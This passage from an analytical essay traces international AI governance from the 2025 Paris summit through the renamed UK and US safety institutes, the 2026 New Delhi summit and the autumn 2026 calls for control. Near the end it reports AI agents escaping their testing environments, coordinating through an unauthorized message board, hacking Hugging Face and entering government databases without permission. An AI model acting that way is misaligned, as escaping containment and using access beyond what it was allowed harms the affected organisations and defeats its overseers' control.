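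Vice President JD Vance defended this policy in Paris. He opened his speech (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*) by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He then said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for workers. He also said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). Towards the end, he conceded that some safety concerns remained, but said that governments should now focus on the opportunity.

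Most of Vance's complaints about regulation were about European rules on online content and personal data, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. He also argued that restrictions would help companies that already dominate the market, an objection that bears directly on the norm. Critics had said the same of the extinction warning in 2023. The argument is a reason to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, but it is less convincing against Biden's order, whose reporting duty fell on those companies and hardly affected the start-ups and graduate students Vance said he wanted to protect.

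Vance left after his speech, and the United States gave no official reason for not signing. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders declaration at AI summit* also mentions American concern about the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

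If the Times was right, the Americans got one of the three omissions they wanted. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it does mention the United Nations and the environment. The United States still refused to sign, so its refusal must have had causes other than the frontier risk norm. But the demand it made during the drafting is evidence against the norm, since a government that accepted the danger would have had little reason to forbid any mention of it. This evidence is second-hand, however, and France had chosen its new agenda well before Trump took office, so American pressure cannot fully explain what the statement left out.

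Taken one at a time, the three parts of the norm give different results. The United States did not deny the danger in public. It did undo its main legal expression of the duty, and Vance presented this as right in itself, which is what one would expect from a reversal. He phrased his objection as one to "excessive" and "overly precautionary" rules, as if the dispute were only about how to apply the duty. But he named no danger that would justify a rule, and without one the objection comes close to denying the duty altogether. As for joint action, he offered other countries partnership with the United States and wanted international rules that would help the industry grow. All of this would be just as true if the United States had signed. (American policy on frontier risks did not stay where Vance left it.)

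### The United Kingdom

Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of it but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross, gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross 2025). At the summit, Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

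The first objection is accurate. In the paragraph on governance, the signatories recognized a need for dialogue, took note of discussions elsewhere and promised to avoid duplication, but did not say who would do what. The complaint is odd coming from Britain, which had drafted the Bletchley Declaration. That declaration was hardly clearer about who should act, though it did commit governments to a programme of work on a defined set of risks.

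The second objection is harder to interpret. A footnote in the French press version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which excludes military questions, but it also says that earlier summits took the same approach. The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the words "national security", but it does have a passage on cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control, which the Paris statement lacks. If these were the "harder questions", Britain refused to sign because the statement did too little to support the norm. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was still willing to say that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic", in a remark that Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes.

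Not everyone believed the official explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street also said that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The word "opportunity" suggests a concern other than catastrophic risk. Journalists had heard in advance that Britain might stay out after the Americans raised concerns, and the government had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with the new US administration. Downing Street denied any link with the American decision. The suspicion that there was one is plausible, but nobody has produced conclusive evidence.

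The stated reason matters even if it was a pretext, because governments choose justifications that they expect others to accept. If the British government had wanted only to please Washington, it could have repeated Vance's case against regulation. Instead, it said the statement was too weak on security, which presupposes that governments ought to deal with security threats. Britain's refusal to sign is therefore no evidence that it denied these threats or governments' duty to address them, and may be slight evidence that it still accepted both. The refusal does suggest that Britain had become less willing to compromise for the sake of joint action, because it could have signed the text and published its reservations. It could also have proposed a stronger text with other countries, but there is no sign that it tried. The emphasis on security went beyond this explanation, since the government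 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact said in a press release the same day that the refusal damaged Britain's credibility (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). The Law Gazette noted that Britain and the United States seemed to have refused for opposite reasons, but most headlines mentioned them together. The British government wanted to be known for taking frontier risks seriously, and it had associated itself with a government that had just told the summit to stop worrying about them.

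### Critics and defenders

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS reports that many civil society groups that had welcomed Bletchley were also disappointed, because governments were saying less about the risks even though models had become much more capable. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly complains that governments stopped discussing the prospect of systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, and what to do about it, just as the heads of the leading companies were predicting such systems within about five years. Other company leaders preferred the new tone. Sundar Pichai of Google told the summit that the biggest risk was missing out. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation.

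In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green regretted the lack of progress on governance but welcomed the move away from Bletchley's "AI safety" framing. Some people who want more regulation of AI, then, don't want it organized around catastrophe.

The organizers seem not to have answered the charge that they had pushed safety aside, but their speeches and texts suggest a defence. DW reported that Macron said in his closing address that he also wanted to cut red tape, but that AI needed regulation so that people could trust it. Singh and Verdier treat safety frameworks as one tool among several in a broad approach to governance, which is reasonable if most countries will be affected by AI through everyday use and work long before it causes a catastrophe. France could add that it had kept China and the United States in the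 same meeting and had given the scientific report a place in the programme. This defence supports a broad agenda but is weaker on what the summit left out, because a government can build trust in AI products, for example by labelling deepfakes, without doing anything to control dangerous ones.

Critics and participants disagreed about where the work on frontier risks should go next. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the United Nations process and other existing bodies. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a smaller group to do the work through separate channels. He advised against returning the next summit, in India, to Bletchley's goals, because extreme risks, economic growth and social inequality would interfere with one another on a single agenda. Britain and the United States had the best technical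 expertise and most of the leading companies, so he proposed that their institutes test models together and bring in allies later, with countries such as Singapore acting as go-betweens with China. He thought Washington would accept this more readily than broad regulation. The proposal depends on the two institutes keeping their staff and their focus on catastrophic risks, which neither government had promised in Paris.

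## The renamed safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after the Paris summit closed, and the United States renamed its own in June 2025. Both governments dropped the word "safety". They may have been abandoning the work they founded the institutes to do, or only describing it differently. The institutes' tasks, tests, funding and staff are better evidence of whether the work changed than their names are.

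### The institutes under their first name

Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley Park summit, and built it out of the existing Frontier AI Taskforce. The technology secretary, Donelan, described it to a House of Lords committee as the first state-backed organization focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. In the foreword to the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the government called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute would test new models before and after release. Its remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to unlikely but extreme risks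 (Government Business, *UK launches AI Safety Institute*).

The American institute, part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied the risks of AI and advised on how to reduce them. Under Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow its guidelines on testing, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The American and British institutes also jointly tested a model before its release, according to NIST. Sunak had called for this kind of government testing in 2023, but both institutes needed the companies' consent, which is why Britain could still be waiting for access to some models six months after Bletchley.

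### The AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would keep studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would also gain a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, to work on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

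Hogarth's claim doesn't quite match the founding remit, which had included bias. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. For bias, that is correct. But bias is not a catastrophic risk, so the government could drop it without abandoning any part of the frontier risk norm. (Kyle's department said it would deal with bias through other programmes.)

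Loss of control matters more here, but ministers did not mention it in the press release, where every example involved people misusing AI. Kyle (2025) raised it ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Citing Bengio's report, he wrote that risks might come not just from malicious users but "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". His written statement to Parliament the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), presented the institute as critical to dealing with both kinds of risk. Loss of control therefore stayed on the British agenda after the institute was renamed.

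The new crime work might still draw attention away from frontier risks. Fraud and abuse images do serious harm, but fairly ordinary models are enough for both, and studying them doesn't reveal whether the next model will evade oversight. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* instead objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, because AI Now expected the government to turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' weaknesses could endanger national security. A testing body that works closely with a military customer may find it harder to tell that customer not to use a model.

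DSIT (2025) allocated Britain's AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a cash cut of about 9 per cent. It described this funding as enough to maintain current operations. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had reported the four-year total of £240 million in June 2025. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money would pay for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

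The Treasury package also included £165 million for biosecurity, most of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. On the day of the renaming, Britain had announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services and economic growth. The government therefore wants help from companies whose models its institute tests, which gives it a reason to avoid public quarrels with them. This does not show that the institute has softened any result.

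### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Lutnick thus justified keeping the center on national security grounds while objecting to the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would pay more attention to commercial AI's potential while still evaluating its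 safety.

Lutnick gave the center six tasks:

- Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for capabilities that may threaten national security.
- Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and international competition in AI.
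- Look for security flaws and malign foreign influence, such as hidden backdoors, in adversaries' systems.
- Coordinate testing methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The second task preserved much of the old institute's purpose but limited the tests to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". If "demonstrable" covers any risk a laboratory can test for, most of the dangers that governments described in Seoul still qualify, but if it means harm that has already happened, the center would have to ignore most catastrophic risks until they had caused harm. Lutnick did not list loss of control, and he mentioned covert behaviour by AI systems only in connection with adversaries' models.

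The sixth task conflicts with the norm more directly. Under the norm, governments should manage frontier risks together, but the United States had now told its testing body to resist "unnecessary" rules from other governments. That word leaves room for rules that Washington considers justified, but Lutnick gave no example.

By March 2026 the center's priorities had moved further from catastrophic risk. In a presentation that month, NIST (2026) listed the center's five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Tests for dangerous capabilities could come under secure deployment, but NIST did not list them as a separate focus area.

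### The American center's work in 2026

The center nevertheless gained access to more models. By June 2026 it had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These let it test models before and after release. They build on earlier agreements, which the center had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions. The center's remit gives it no power to demand a model or stop a release, so testing still depends on the companies' consent.

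The center's published evaluations include models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and, in summer 2026, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was one of the Seoul signatories that missed the deadline for a safety framework. Testing Chinese models is useful for safety because anyone can download an open model and run it without its developer's safeguards. But it also serves the center's task of tracking America's competitors, so these evaluations are poor evidence of how seriously the center takes the risks of American models.

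Such evidence has become harder to find. The Associated Press reported that by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. In April the center's director lost the job within days of starting. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director since then. Two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

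The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its institute. The Associated Press called it "tiny" and reported departures, but gave no headcount. A September opinion article in Mint, *AI oversight*, made the same comparison and called the British institute the best-funded of its kind in the world. The United States has the smaller testing budget even though most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money.

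In October 2026 the center returned to loss of control, a subject that Lutnick had left out. With the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that they apply when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained it before the agents resume work, and notify the government. The agencies adapted the guidance from the handling of ordinary cyber incidents. It appeared after a summer of reports about agents escaping their makers' control, which suggests that the center began to treat this risk as "demonstrable"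 once it had happened on a small scale.

By then the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* says the near-term effects will probably be mostly administrative. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* supports this, since its list of tasks repeats Lutnick's almost word for word, with the new term inserted. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one had no bearing on the norm.

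### The international network

The Seoul leaders' plan for cooperation between institutes took effect on 21 November 2024 in San Francisco. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) names ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India did not join. ANSA's *International network of AI safety institutes makes debut* (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to propose ways to reduce them.

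A year later the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the same ten members as at the launch, including the United States.

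The United States remained a member of the network even though it withdrew its support from the *International AI Safety Report* at about the same time. A government that wants to avoid any common statement on catastrophic risk can accept a measurement network more easily than the report, because the network's members only have to agree on how to test AI, while the report draws conclusions about how dangerous it is. The new name may have helped to keep the United States in, but the members did not give that as a reason for the change.

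Since then the network has met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation. The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents shared methods as a basis for both trust in AI and its adoption. Common methods are valuable because governments cannot compare results from tests that measure different things. But agreeing on how to measure a danger does not settle how much of it to accept or what to do about it, and the Seoul plan for thresholds failed over those same questions. The Paris Call of November 2026 mentions the network, so governments still regard it as useful.

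### Withdrawal or protection

In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, an opinion article published by Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a retreat, with priorities shifting from public accountability and reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". On this reading, governments recast the same work as national security, which may have protected it from politicians who disliked the language of safety. The table compares what the two readings predict with what happened.

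| Evidence | If governments were withdrawing | If governments were recasting the work | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cuts or neglect | Steady or growing budgets | A small planned cut, then a large increase | $10 million a year |
| Testing | Fewer models to test | Continued access to models | Orders to test open and closed models | New agreements with three developers |
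| Weapons and cyberattacks | Governments drop them | They become the main subjects | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Governments drop it | It survives as a security threat | Kept, in Kyle's letter | Omitted in 2025, covered by guidance in October 2026 |
| Published results | Fewer, for lack of work | Fewer, because of secrecy | Still publishing | Evaluation reports stopped by August 2026 |

The predictions of withdrawal were mostly wrong in Britain. The government dropped subjects outside the frontier risk norm, kept those inside it and eventually added money. It is harder to show that the new name protected the institute, because Labour had promised before taking office to regulate the most powerful models and might have kept the institute under any name. But the security label probably made the later funding easier to defend, since the Treasury announced the £120 million together with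 money for cyber defence and biosecurity.

The American record is mixed. Trump revoked the duty to report tests to the government but kept the body that had helped to carry them out, and its agreements with companies increased. This favours the protection reading, since an administration so hostile to Biden's AI policy could have closed the institute. However, the center's small budget and changes of leadership fit a government that gave the work little importance. The center's task of resisting foreign regulation is a departure from the norm that continuity cannot explain. The end of published evaluations fits both readings, since outsiders cannot tell whether the center has less to report or more to hide.

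Secrecy is also the main drawback of treating safety as security. In October 2026 Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group in New York, told the Associated Press (AP) that the administration was presenting model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Some critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, because a government can fund tests generously and still conceal the results.

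Secret testing makes joint action harder because, even if a state is managing the danger well, other states cannot check its work or learn from it. Kyle promised to share British research with allies, and the network lets its ten members compare methods. Neither arrangement includes China, and the American center tests Chinese models partly as the products of an adversary.

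## New Delhi, February 2026

India took the summit series further in the direction France had chosen. The AI Impact Summit had three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, on human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and social good. It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, and by far the largest. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives an attendance of 300,000. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, put it at about 600,000, with 22 heads of state or government and more than 300 exhibitors. A senior official at India's technology ministry said that opening the summit to the public was an attempt to democratize it.

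### Frontier risk at the summit

Catastrophic risk had a small place in the programme. Bengio presented the second edition of his scientific report. Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect said in one session that India faced frontier risks as well as immediate harms such as misinformation, according to Voice&Data's *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law*. Brookings researchers who attended the discussions on testing found that these mostly showed how hard testing had become, because new models outgrow the existing tests.

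One of the seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues report that it proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems in the Global South. In the final declaration, governments recognized a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose, so the word "safety" seems to have been dropped from the name.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that participants had discussed loss of control and national security risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Nolan (2026) quotes him in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* and reports that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related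 technology within two years. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure supplies of computer chips and counter China's efforts in AI.

### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen companies signed. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among them, and Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen. The companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymized, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that officials and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultures. The table compares these promises with the two earlier sets.

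| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven, then eight more | Sixteen, then four more | Thirteen |
| What they test for | Help with weapons and cyberattacks, self-copying, and other dangers | Severe risks, measured against thresholds | Performance across languages and cultures |
| What they publish | Each model's capabilities and limits | A safety framework | Findings on how people use AI |
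| When they must stop | No condition | If they cannot keep risks below the threshold | No condition |

The New Delhi commitments have "frontier" in their name but do not deal with catastrophic risk. A company could keep both promises and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons. Testing in more languages may improve safety somewhat, since a safeguard that works in English can fail in another language, but the stated purpose is to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets.

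The companies did not withdraw their Seoul promises, but their new ones do not build on them. Vaishnaw knew about thresholds, because he had drawn attention to them that month in his foreword to Bengio's report. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. His view is generous, since the new commitments include less on safety than those of 2023.

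### The declaration

The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’* counted 86 countries and two international organizations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The final list, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text, has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Singh and colleagues overcount by two, listing 92 countries plus the two organizations. The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration.

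The delay probably had little to do with the wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper dated 10 February, contains a draft almost identical to the final text.

Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments wrote that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to maximizing AI's benefits. They added that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognized the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They did not say what AI should be secure against, and a model that nobody can steal or tamper with can still help someone build a pathogen.

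The declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "harm", and it does not mention frontier models, the safety institutes or any earlier summit. In Paris, governments had at least promised to address risks to information integrity and had commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. By Singh and colleagues' count, references to AI safety fell from 15 in the Bletchley Declaration to 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the declaration also omits the United Nations' new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The declaration therefore neither addresses catastrophic risk nor refers readers to another forum that might.

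The initiatives in the declaration are voluntary, so a government could ignore all of them without breaching it. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short text, and governments only "take note" of most of the initiatives. These include a network of scientific institutions and principles for retraining workers. Two others are the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to basic AI resources, and the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects that have produced measurable benefits.

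### Why the United States could sign

On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that the change was much more than cosmetic. He complained that the United Nations' Global Dialogue and similar forums maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

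Endorsing the declaration did not contradict this speech, because the declaration does not establish any global governance. The governments promised to respect national sovereignty and gave no international body any power over AI. The text also avoids nearly everything that Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not mention existential risk or the United Nations, or use the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "sustainable". The environmental agenda is reduced to a passage on energy and natural resources. Before Kratsios spoke, India had already prepared a text that Washington could accept.

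Brookings suggests that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but the United States also had a commercial reason to sign a declaration in favour of wider access to AI, because it wanted to supply the technology. In his speech, Kratsios promoted the American AI Exports Program, which offers other countries American chips and models on which to build their own "sovereign" AI. He also announced new financing for developing countries and a group of Peace Corps volunteers who would help them use the technology.

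The speech matters more for the frontier risk norm than the endorsement does. In Paris, Vance had conceded that some safety concerns remained. Kratsios did not, and by calling the risks "speculative" he came closer to denying them. He said that regulatory and other policy frameworks were "necessary" to earn the public's trust, but his examples were protecting children, preventing censorship, respecting intellectual property and safeguarding workers. His rejection of joint action was a dispute over validity, because he objected to global governance itself, not to a particular version of it.

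Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. In Paris it had called the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration has nothing on global governance and only a few vague lines on security. Perhaps those lines were enough for the British government, or perhaps it did not want to offend India. But if it had applied the same standard both times, it would probably have refused again. This makes it more plausible that Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because the United States did.

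### Breadth and content

The hosts' case starts from the fact that most states do not develop frontier models. According to Nolan, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Other governments want to know whether they can afford the technology, whether it works in their languages, and whether a foreign supplier could cut them off. Singh and colleagues argue that the summit established access and development as "legitimate organizing principles" for international cooperation, rather than matters to take up once safety questions are settled. They also see the American and Chinese endorsements as proof that a country of the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation.

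One example is Adalat AI, a system for courtrooms in India. The Impact Commons describes the money, staff and technology that Adalat AI needs, and courts in African countries with a similar legal tradition are now trying it. Sharing such experience could help a justice ministry more than a declaration on loss of control would.

Critics replied that the declaration does little even for access. The Tribune's *India's AI ambition faces structural limits* noted that none of the new platforms requires reporting or verification and that no institution is clearly responsible for carrying out the plans. Nolan wrote that governments had avoided the fact that a handful of economies and companies hold the computing power, data and expertise. A CircleID blog post, *AI*, said the text fell far short of what the major developing digital markets needed. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca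 and Okolo, 2026) reported criticism that companies had captured the event and civil society groups had been kept out, despite the huge attendance. Many of these critics were not asking for a return to Bletchley's agenda.

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI offers a rough test of how committed the declaration's 92 supporters were. They took note of the charter in the declaration, but only 25 countries and international organizations endorsed it, even though it is also voluntary and concerns the subject the hosts cared about most. The broad support for the declaration shows that governments wanted to be associated with India's summit, but it is poor evidence of what they were prepared to do afterwards.

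The hosts' case also does not justify the silence on catastrophic risk. Countries that import AI would be exposed to a dangerous model but have no authority over its developer, so they arguably have more reason than the United States or China to want a recognized duty on the states where developers are based. India could have made that demand alongside its demand for access, but it would probably have lost the American endorsement.

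### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host the next summit. The United Arab Emirates will host the one after that, in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Parmelin's view was almost the opposite of Kratsios's. He warned against a monopoly or duopoly in AI and wanted other countries to organize and create global governance.

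The Swiss government set out its plans in August 2026. In the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), it chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities for the meeting on 21 and 22 June 2027:

- AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all.
- Trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

The word "safe", absent from the New Delhi declaration, has returned, but it describes the use of AI. At Bletchley and in Seoul, governments also worried about what developers build and release, and about models that evade human control without anyone misusing them. A summit could do a lot for safe use, for instance by training officials or setting standards for hospitals, without discussing either concern.

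Rediff reported that Swiss officials also want to build on all four earlier summits and establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance. Such processes could matter more for the norm than the theme, because each host has so far set its own agenda, which allowed France and India to drop the subjects Britain and South Korea had started with. A standing programme of work would make it harder for future hosts to do the same.

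The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. One of the Carnegie India essays had proposed that Switzerland start talks on a similar institution for AI that would independently audit models for all countries. Testing is expensive, and large companies and a few state institutes do most of it. The Swiss announcements do not include this proposal. But according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the priorities are meant to leave room for new developments, and governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in preparatory events. Supporters of the norm could use those events to get catastrophic risk back onto the agenda.

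## The calls of autumn 2026 at the United Nations and in Paris

Catastrophic risk returned to the diplomatic agenda in September 2026, nine months before the Geneva summit and outside the summit series. The change began in July, when a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts this attack and mentions that agents also breached government systems. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

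These incidents weakened an old objection to the norm. In 2023 sceptics could dismiss loss of control as speculation because the evidence for it came from laboratories and thought experiments. By autumn 2026 agents had entered real networks without permission. Harm on a very large scale was still a forecast, but governments could now point to small cases of the behaviour they had described in Seoul.

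On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models also published an open letter asking for a way to slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories wanted international coordination because of a common fear, noted by Fortune (2026), that a pause would hand China the advantage.

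The 2026 letter asked only for the means to arrange a halt, which its signatories said did not yet exist, whereas the 2023 pause letter had demanded an immediate halt. The new request was more modest, but it came from people whose own work a slowdown would restrict. It placed no immediate burden on their employers, because the task fell to governments.

### The Call for Control

The first governments to respond together were led by two countries that had not been at Bletchley. On 21 September the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement at United Nations headquarters in New York. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders wrote that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", and cited the recent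 cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and entering real systems. They made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
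- United Nations members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

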